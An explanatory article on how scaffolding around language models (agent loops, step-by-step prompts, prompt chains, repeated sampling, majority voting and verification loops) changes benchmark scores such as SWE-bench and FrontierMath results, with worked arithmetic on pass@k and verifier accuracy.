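# Scaffolding around language models: how prompting pipelines and agent structures change measured capability

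## What is a scaffold, and what does a benchmark score measure?

A large language model takes in text and returns text. It answers one prompt and stops, keeps no memory of the exchange, and cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Coding assistants, research agents and similar products therefore surround the model with ordinary software that writes the prompts, runs programs for it, stores what happened earlier and ends the work. This software is called the scaffold, or the harness in many recent papers.

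Much of what the public knows about a model's ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A model is always tested inside some scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change the score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached at best 62.7% on a benchmark of puzzle games in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

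### One bug, with and without a loop

The SWE-bench project publishes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and similar requests from open-source Python projects. For example, a user might report that a function crashes whenever it receives an empty list. Human annotators checked that the descriptions were clear and the tests correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the grader runs the project's test suite and counts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the parts that already worked still work. The pass rate is the share of tasks that a system solves. One percentage point is five tasks, and a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of ten percentage points, which means the system solves a quarter more tasks than before.

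The simplest scaffold sends a single prompt. It pastes in the bug report, adds whatever source files someone selected beforehand, and asks for a corrected version. If the bug is in a file left out of the prompt, or if the correction contains a typing error, the model cannot find out.

An agent loop gives the model the same report and a way to run commands. Its first reply may ask for a search for the function's name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model can then open the file, write a small test that reproduces the crash, edit the code, run the test, read the error message and edit again. In outline:

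```
history = [system prompt, tool descriptions, bug report]
repeat:
    context = fit(history, context window)
    reply   = model(context)
    action  = read_action(reply)
    if action is "submit" or the budget is spent: stop
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + [reply, result]
return the changed files
```

In this loop, the model only requests actions, and the software carries them out. Willison's guide for programmers, *How coding agents work*, explains that the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) lists the available tools and a format for requesting them. The model writes a request in that format as part of its reply, and the software extracts the request, executes it and puts the result into the next prompt.

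Models process text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold has to resend the history each time, and the input grows with every step until it no longer fits in the window. The `fit` function in the third line then has to drop or shorten part of the history.

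In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop the form that most later agents follow. They prompted Google's PaLM-540B to alternate between thoughts and actions. Thoughts are free text with no effect on the outside world, while each action returns an observation. For factual questions, the model's actions were to search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer.

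On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more articles, the loop scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step from memory. On Fever, a set of claims to check, the loop scored higher, at 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues then read 200 HotpotQA transcripts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the memory-only prompt's failures and none of the loop's. Of the loop's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same step, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where the model must act to complete the task, the loop beat systems trained specifically for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points.

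Software repair is more like the web shop task than the quiz, because the model benefits from interacting with its environment. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) ran a model in a loop with commands designed for it to search, view and edit code. This system solved 12.5% of the original SWE-bench tasks at the first attempt, far more than earlier systems that could not interact with the code.

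### What a scaffold can contain

The loop above is a bare minimum. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from a public leaderboard of agents, count much more as scaffolding, from document search to voting among several answers. The main parts are these:

| Part | What it does | In the bug-fixing case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Tells the model to reproduce the crash before it edits anything |
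| Tools | Offer actions that the model can request | Search files, edit them, run tests |
| Memory | Keeps information outside the context window and brings it back later | Stores a note on files already ruled out |
| Retries | Repeat a step or a whole attempt after an error | Ask again when a reply contains no readable command |
| Sampling and voting | Collect several answers and choose among them | Produce five fixes and keep the most frequent one |
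| Checking | Tests an answer before accepting it | Runs the test suite on the proposed fix |
| Calls to other models | Hand over part of the work | Let a cheaper model search the code |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run | Stops on submission or after 100 steps |

A scaffold need not contain an open-ended loop. *SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys scaffolds for fixing bugs, which differ widely. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. RepairAgent changes which tools the model may use at each stage of the work. Agentless does without free interaction and sends every bug through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair.

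*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, reduces this variety to three procedures. The first selects what the model sees (the `fit` line in the pseudocode), the second carries out the reply and updates the state of the task (the lines that read and run the action and extend the history), and the third determines when the run ends (the `stop` condition). Everything in the table elaborates one of these three. Voting, for instance, belongs to the second because it turns several replies into one update.

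Papers differ on where the scaffold's outer boundary lies. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts every setting outside the network as part of the harness, including the token limit and which model to call. *MedicalHarness* includes the sampling settings (which control how much a model's replies vary) in the scaffold, but not the model or its context window. Two studies that both changed "the harness" may therefore have changed different things.

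The vocabulary is unsettled too. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats given to the model, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, but notes that in many products "harness" covers both. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two overlap in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the instructions and the tool list. One word for the whole layer is enough for interpreting scores, as long as it excludes what Anthropic calls an evaluation harness, the software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them.

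Developers first train the model, a neural network, on a very large body of text, then shape it further in a stage called post-training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) lists the usual methods: training on worked examples, training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good results. Post-training can also teach a network to call tools and recover from its own errors. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that some behaviour scaffolds used to supply has moved into the models in this way, so the boundary between model and scaffold shifts from one generation to the next.

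### Four things behind one number

A pass rate on a benchmark depends on at least four things:

S(model, scaffold, budget, task set)

The budget is the amount of text, money or time that the system may spend on a task. The arguments of S can be listed in any order, but none can be left out. Headlines usually report S as if it depended only on the model.

Take two published scores, one for model M in scaffold X with budget b on task set T, the other for model N in scaffold Y with budget b′ on task set T′. Their difference splits exactly into four steps, each of which changes one thing:

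```
S(M,X,b,T) − S(N,Y,b′,T′)
  =  S(M,X,b,T)  − S(N,X,b,T)      (model)
  +  S(N,X,b,T)  − S(N,Y,b,T)      (scaffold)
  +  S(N,Y,b,T)  − S(N,Y,b′,T)     (budget)
  +  S(N,Y,b′,T) − S(N,Y,b′,T′)    (task set)
```

Only the first line compares the models. The other three are guaranteed to be zero only if X = Y, b = b′ and T = T′. Someone who has just the two published numbers knows only the first and last terms of this chain, so they cannot work out how much of the difference is due to the model.

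Scores from different scaffolds are often compared as if only the model had changed. Gemini 3 Pro solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, whose loop takes about 100 lines of code, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*. The gain over the 12.5% from 2024 cannot be credited to the newer model alone, because the scaffold also changed and the older figure comes from the full benchmark, before annotators filtered out the faulty tasks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects more recent news coverage, including TNW's own, that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for another OpenAI model tested in a different scaffold.

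Even small differences count as a change of scaffold. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of its own minimal scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 read the model's commands from plain text, while version 2 uses a tool-calling format, and the two also handle sampling settings differently. *MedicalHarness* illustrates what a strict comparison of scaffolds requires. It holds fixed the tasks and their environments, the exact model version, the system that serves the model, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds.

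The budget is hard to hold fixed across scaffolds because they use it up at different rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on 642 coding tasks and recorded 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi, against 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. An equal cap on tokens could cut off runs in one scaffold that would have finished in the other, while an equal cap on steps would allow them to use different numbers of tokens, so an evaluator has to choose which to equalise.

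The first line of the decomposition compares M and N *in scaffold X*, and the result may differ in scaffold Y. For example, with invented numbers, M might score 60% in X and 70% in Y, while N scores 64% in X and 66% in Y. N then leads by four points in X but trails by four in Y, and both results are correct. Statisticians call this an interaction. When it is large, we can say which model is better only for a particular scaffold.

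Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that the scaffold mattered less than the model. The decomposition holds either way, but the more the scaffold matters, the more misleading a careless comparison is likely to be.

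### Which scaffold for which question?

People use benchmark scores to decide which model is better, to predict how well a product will work, and to estimate the most a model could be made to do. Each of these uses requires a different scaffold.

Comparing models requires running them all in the same scaffold, with equal budgets and the same tasks. SWE-bench runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, and its maintainers deliberately do not tune the set-up for higher scores. The resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold, and it may put a model trained to work in a different one at a disadvantage. Testing each model in several scaffolds takes more runs but shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered records, runs nine models in each of five scaffolds, including a plain ReAct loop, and so produces 45 results instead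 of nine.

A product should be tested with the scaffold its customers will use, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend, with the budget they will pay for and on tasks that resemble theirs. The buyer gets the model and scaffold together, so there is no need to isolate the model. Zhang and colleagues regard the combined performance of model and scaffold as the only well-defined reading of an ordinary agent score. That seems right for a score published without further detail, but a comparison under a disclosed common scaffold is also well defined, though narrower than readers tend to assume.

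To estimate the most a model could do, Gundlach and colleagues advise running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. A minimal common scaffold works well for ranking models, but it is a poor choice here because a low score may reflect a missing tool. In testing for dangerous capabilities, the maximum matters most, because the concern is what a determined person could get out of the model, and a low score can give false reassurance.

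Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, scaffolding or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model could do with better elicitation. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because someone may always find a better scaffold, so a measured score is a lower bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, so a tester who stopped at 33% would have underestimated the model by at least 29 points. Further training may make existing behaviour more reliable or bring new behaviour within reach, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* uses "elicitation" only for the former. For a safety test, this distinction matters less than the size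 of the possible gain. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggests adding a safety margin to measured results, because the developer, or outsiders who have stolen the model, may improve the system before the next test.

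## How do step-by-step prompts and repeated attempts raise a score?

The easiest ways to get more out of a model are to change the wording of the prompt or to ask the same question several times. Neither requires tools, an agent loop, or any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Both can change the score because a language model writes its reply by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and drawing from those probabilities. Changing the prompt therefore changes which answers are likely. Because the draw is partly random, a second attempt may also succeed where the first failed.

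### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples show what a short instruction leaves unspecified, such as which labels the model may use, how long the answer should be and how to distinguish two similar categories.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 models with publicly available weights, with and without examples in the prompt. One task was to sort 204 Ukrainian news texts by topic, and the other was to predict the outcomes of 196 Ukrainian court cases. Among the ten models that produced usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points on the news but only 3.4 on the court cases, where Ovcharov had cut each example to 300 characters to fit small context windows. Mistral 7B rose from 6.9% to 54.4% on the news. Guessing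 among the seven topics would have scored about 14%, so without examples the model was probably getting the answer format wrong. Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse on both tasks when given examples. When Ovcharov blocked it from attending to them, its news accuracy recovered from 55.9% to 59.3%, which suggests that the content of the examples had lowered its accuracy.

Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that adding examples to the prompt lowered the score in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task, by as much as 26 points. One proposed explanation is that examples of rare outcomes distort the model's estimate of how common those outcomes are. On *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about absurd situations, DeepSeek-R1 scored perfectly without examples and between 0.88 and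 0.98 with them. But *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) shows large gains from examples for recent closed models with their reasoning turned off or down. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% on a task of tracking positions in a graph once the prompt included 32 examples. An evaluator therefore has to test the prompt with and without examples on the specific model and task.

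### Writing out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began each prompt with eight maths word problems and solutions written out in ordinary sentences. They compared this with a prompt whose examples gave only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the written steps more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that need a single step, they added very little or lowered the score. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit either, because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

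The usual explanation is that writing out steps lets a model do more computation before it answers. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so an immediate answer has to come from one pass through the network's layers. Written steps add more passes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending the computation beyond those layers. Each intermediate result also becomes part of the input for the next step.

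Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required, then answered. The extra tokens had no content, and the score stayed near the baseline. The dots were shorter than a full written solution, so this test does not fully rule out a benefit from extra computation. In another variant, the model wrote the steps after the answer. The score again stayed near the baseline, which suggests that the gain from step-by-step examples did not come only from helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only the equation helped little on GSM8K. The score rose when the model reasoned in words before answering, so that the answer could depend on the reasoning.

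The result held when different people wrote the examples and when their order changed. Order had mattered more in earlier work that Wei and colleagues cite, where rearranging the same examples moved GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Writing solutions for every new task is laborious, and Kojima and colleagues soon replaced the examples with a general request for step-by-step reasoning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

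*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared step-by-step and direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and found that step-by-step prompting gave large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models scored almost the same with either kind of prompt unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

Asking for steps matters less with models that already produce them, and reasoning models learn in post-training to do so at length. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that the traditional prompt may even interfere with a reasoning-specialised model's own style, though there is still little evidence for this. A reasoning prompt can also help one model and hurt another on the same benchmark. In the spatial reasoning test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's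 score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points at the same level. At another level, where the answer had to follow a strict data format, most of the models stopped producing valid output when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A scaffold that accepted free text and extracted the answer from it might have recorded a quite different effect.

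### Splitting a task into stages

A prompt chain divides a task among several calls to the model and feeds the output of each into the next. To fix a bug, the model might first receive a list of the project's files and pick the one that probably contains the fault. In the second call it receives that file and identifies the faulty lines, and in the third it writes a correction. The bug-fixing scaffold Agentless works in roughly this way.

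A chain of prompts can help an unchanged model because each call contains less irrelevant text and asks for only one thing. Ordinary code can also check what passes between stages, for instance to confirm that a named file exists. But errors accumulate. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time and no stage repairs an earlier mistake, the whole chain succeeds 0.9³ = 73% of the time. At 80% per stage, the figure drops to 51%. If a single prompt solves 60% of the tasks, the chain does better at 90% per stage but worse at 80%.

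Checking between stages makes a chain more likely to succeed. If the scaffold catches every failed stage and repeats it once, with the same chance of success, a 90% stage becomes a 99% stage and a three-stage chain succeeds 97% of the time. Much of a chain's benefit may therefore come from the opportunity to check work between stages. Unlike an agent loop, however, a fixed sequence cannot go back to look at another file if the third stage reveals that the first chose the wrong one.

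### Repeated sampling

The scaffold can also run the whole attempt again. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89.

That 0.89 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct. A user needs one answer, and choosing one of the ten at random gives a correct answer 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The system can reach the higher figure only if a test suite, a proof checker or a knowledgeable person can identify a correct answer.

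Independence is a reasonable assumption for fresh attempts at one problem from one prompt. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined logs of a small Llama model that had answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions, and found that a problem's success rate hardly varied between sessions. The assumption fails across a benchmark, because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. If the first attempt fails, the problem is probably one of the hard ones, so the second attempt is more likely to fail too. Suppose the model has p = 0.4 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, perhaps because the scaffold left out a file those problems require. The average is again 0.2, but pass@10 is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 0.50. Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to a benchmark's average success rate always gives too high a figure when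 difficulty varies.

Evaluators avoid this error by estimating pass@k for each problem and averaging afterwards. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, introduced both the measure and the standard estimator, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). The evaluator runs a problem n times, counts c successes, and computes the chance that k of those n runs, drawn without replacement, include at least one success:

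estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two successes in ten runs give an estimated pass@5 of 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made repeated sampling prominent with *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an existing scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench whose fixes touch one file. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Among weak models, Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but the Pythia models still solved none.

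Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive one. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This comparison favours DeepSeek because a task counted as solved if any of its five attempts passed the benchmark's tests, and a programmer with a new bug report may have no test to identify a correct attempt.

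Without such tests, a system misses most of the gain. On MATH, a set of harder maths problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. When the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

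In many of the 2024 experiments, each doubling of attempts raised pass@k by a similar amount. If that continued indefinitely, enough attempts would solve any benchmark. Epoch AI tested this in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) by running 32 attempts with GPT-5 on each of 290 difficult maths problems, with ten times the usual token budget.

| Runs per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
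|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Going from one GPT-5 run to two added 5.4 points on FrontierMath, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. The full set of runs took roughly 32 times the computation of a single run. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none. A problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved on each attempt could easily remain unsolved after 100 more, so this test does not rule out success with further attempts. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in the collection had solved, whereas the 32 GPT-5 runs added only one such problem. In this case, a new tool led to more newly solved problems than further sampling did. Newer models have since scored higher. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a pass@10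 of 38% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and later models have exceeded that figure.

### Choosing by vote

When nothing can check the answers, a scaffold can use self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM-540B and raised its GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argued that this works because the many correct ways to reason through a problem all lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

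The arithmetic is simplest with two possible answers and five independent votes. If each vote is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right when at least three are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already tends to give, so the two figures move towards 1 and 0 as votes are added. A test split equally between the two kinds of question would score 50% however many votes are taken. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out the general case, in which accuracy can rise, fall or change direction as the votes increase, depending on the mix of questions.

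When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which the scaffold draws nine votes from a pool of twenty responses, eight right and twelve wrong. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the wrong responses all differ, but 20.5% of the time if they all agree. The two cases look the same in a log that records only "right" or "wrong" for each response. Voting also requires answers that the software can compare, which is easy for numbers but awkward for software patches, because two patches with different text may do the same thing.

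Recent models start from higher scores and may repeat their mistakes more consistently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage from the same weights. In all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two model sizes), turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

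In a wider set of eight models on the same maths problems, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed 25% of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that did not. The gain in score was smaller for the reasoning models, at 1.1 points against 3.5 for the others, but they began at about 95% and had far less left to gain. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes errors agree more but also leaves fewer problems on which the vote could go either way, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

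In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had a second model choose the answer from several solutions. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on maths problems, using about 15 times the tokens. Loo considers that wasteful. But the extra samples removed four in five of the original errors, which might justify the extra tokens where a mistake would have serious consequences, though that figure rests on a handful of problems.

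Voting over repeated attempts can raise a small model's average score on hard questions while making it less likely to answer many of them correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of 198 hard science questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were fewer but larger. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) found that voting changed between 3% and 10.5% of small models' answers to maths problems from right to wrong, and recommends publishing that rate next to the gain.

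### When is pass@k a fair report?

Pass@k is fair if the people who will use the system can check answers about as well as the grader, can pay for k attempts and lose little when an attempt fails. Mathematics written in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify, nearly meets these conditions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra solved two, for roughly $20,000 in all. Over all attempts, including later ones with larger budgets, it solved five, for more than $220,000, which raised the cost per solved problem from about $10,000 to at least $44,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and two others on one attempt in three. Epoch AI does not present the five as a benchmark score because the set-up varied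 between attempts, but anyone can verify the proofs, regardless of how many attempts failed first.

Pass@k overstates what a system can do when only the benchmark can check the answers, or when guessing works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94. Epoch AI could treat its 32-run results as evidence of ability because FrontierMath's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

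A large k also hides unreliability. Suppose one system solves every problem 10% of the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second leads 50% to 10% on a single attempt, but the first leads 99% to 50% with 50 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, the score comes to count every problem the system has any chance of solving, and proposes reporting the share of problems that a system solves at least a stated fraction of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead recommends reporting the whole curve, from one attempt to 256, because further training can raise the single-attempt score while lowering the score at many attempts. Either method lets readers see whether a comparison uses pass@k for one system and a single attempt for the other.

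An evaluator who runs each problem n times cannot calculate pass@k for k greater than n without further assumptions. Pass@k depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k across the benchmark, where p is the chance that one run solves a given problem, and n runs per problem determine only the first n of these averages. Adding more problems does not help, according to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026). A pass@1,000 calculated from 32 runs per problem therefore depends partly on the distribution of difficulty the evaluator assumed.

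## How do verification loops raise a score, and when do they fail?

Repeated sampling produces a correct answer more often than a system can identify one, and voting can select only the most common answer. A verification loop adds a verifier to judge each proposed answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or the same model. The verifier helps the scaffold decide which answer to keep, and can also return criticism to guide the next attempt.

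### One pass through the loop

In the bug-fixing case, the model proposes a patch, the scaffold runs the tests and returns any error message, and the model revises the patch until the tests pass. If several revisions fail, the scaffold can discard the history and start again from the bug report, because the model may otherwise keep revising a bad first idea indefinitely.

```
repeat up to the limit on fresh starts:
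    answer = propose(task)
    repeat up to the limit on rounds:
        verdict, criticism = check(task, answer)
        if verdict is "accept": return answer
        answer = revise(task, answer, criticism)
return "no answer"
```

A revision can go wrong at several steps. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a 2026 analysis by Li that divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Locating the error seems to matter a good deal. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which telling a model where its error lay improved the correction. A failed test often reports the line of code that crashed, while a bare verdict of "wrong" leaves the model to find the fault itself.

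### Where the verifier gets its information

Tests, proof checkers and simulators provide information that the model did not have, because their results do not depend on what the model expected. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Unit tests examine a program's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, and Brown and colleagues warn that they can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. A simulator's results are reliable only to the extent that it resembles the real system.

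A model that judges an answer only by reading it gets no new evidence. The check can still help, because checking is sometimes easier than solving and a second call allows more computation. But if a false assumption caused the mistake, the check will probably rely on the same assumption. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related "blind spot", in which models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from someone else. Presenting the answer as someone else's work in a separate call may avoid part of this problem.

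### The limit that the verifier sets

Suppose that 20% of proposals are right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 proposals, it accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore 18/26, or 69%. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are right, t the acceptance rate for right proposals and f the acceptance rate for wrong ones,

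share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The loop needs 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) proposals on average before it accepts one, or 3.8 here. Retrying makes an acceptance more likely, but the share of accepted proposals that are correct stays at 69%. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong proposals, that share falls to 18/42, or 43%. The average number of proposals also falls, to 2.4, so the loop looks more efficient with the worse verifier.

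How much a verifier helps depends on the ratio of t, the share of right proposals it accepts, to f, the share of wrong proposals it accepts. If about 20% of proposals are right, a verifier that accepts half of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones would make 93% of accepted answers right, but it would take an average of 9.3 proposals to get each accepted answer.

These figures assume that proposals are independent, that all have the same chance of being right, and that the model learns nothing from criticism. Useful criticism would raise p from one round to the next, and the loop could then beat the limit. Differences in difficulty work against it. In the example used for repeated sampling, where p is 0.4 on half the problems and zero on the rest, the outcome with the original verifier depends on how many proposals the scaffold allows:

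| Most proposals per problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 20 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| No limit | 43% | 57% | 0% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 adds 3 points of right answers and 24 points of wrong ones, because the loop keeps retrying the impossible problems until the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A benchmark that scores wrong and missing answers as zero would record only the 3-point gain.

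Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that resampling cannot lower the verifier's rate of false acceptances, so accuracy has a ceiling regardless of the number of attempts. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. On two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, they found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its rate of false acceptances. They conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

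### Three pipelines

Three recent systems scored far higher than their underlying models did alone. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a loop that verifies and refines proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for research mathematics. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that combines many candidates with a panel of judges on a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

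| System | Benchmark | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4%, GPT-5 38.1%, each choosing the best of its own 32 proofs | 5 of 6 problems with each model |
| Huang and Yang | 2025 university mathematics competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.7% | 94.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 19% | 48% |
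| Land | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 52.9%, at $1.90 per task | 72.9%, at $38.99 per task |

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, the model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it in a second call. This call helps partly because it gives the model more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The same model is then prompted to grade the proof step by step without repairing anything. It lists critical errors, such as false statements, and gaps in the justification. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revises the proof and grades it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious errors persist.

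The benefit of five checks depends on whether their errors are independent. If each check accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones, as before, five independent checks would accept 0.9⁵ = 59% of right proofs and 0.1⁵ = 0.001% of wrong ones. Nearly every accepted proof would be right, and it would take about 8.5 proposals on average to get one accepted. If the grader overlooks the same flaw every time, the last four checks add nothing. Huang and Yang observed that running the grader again would usually catch a critical error it had missed, but they did not measure the grader's accuracy.

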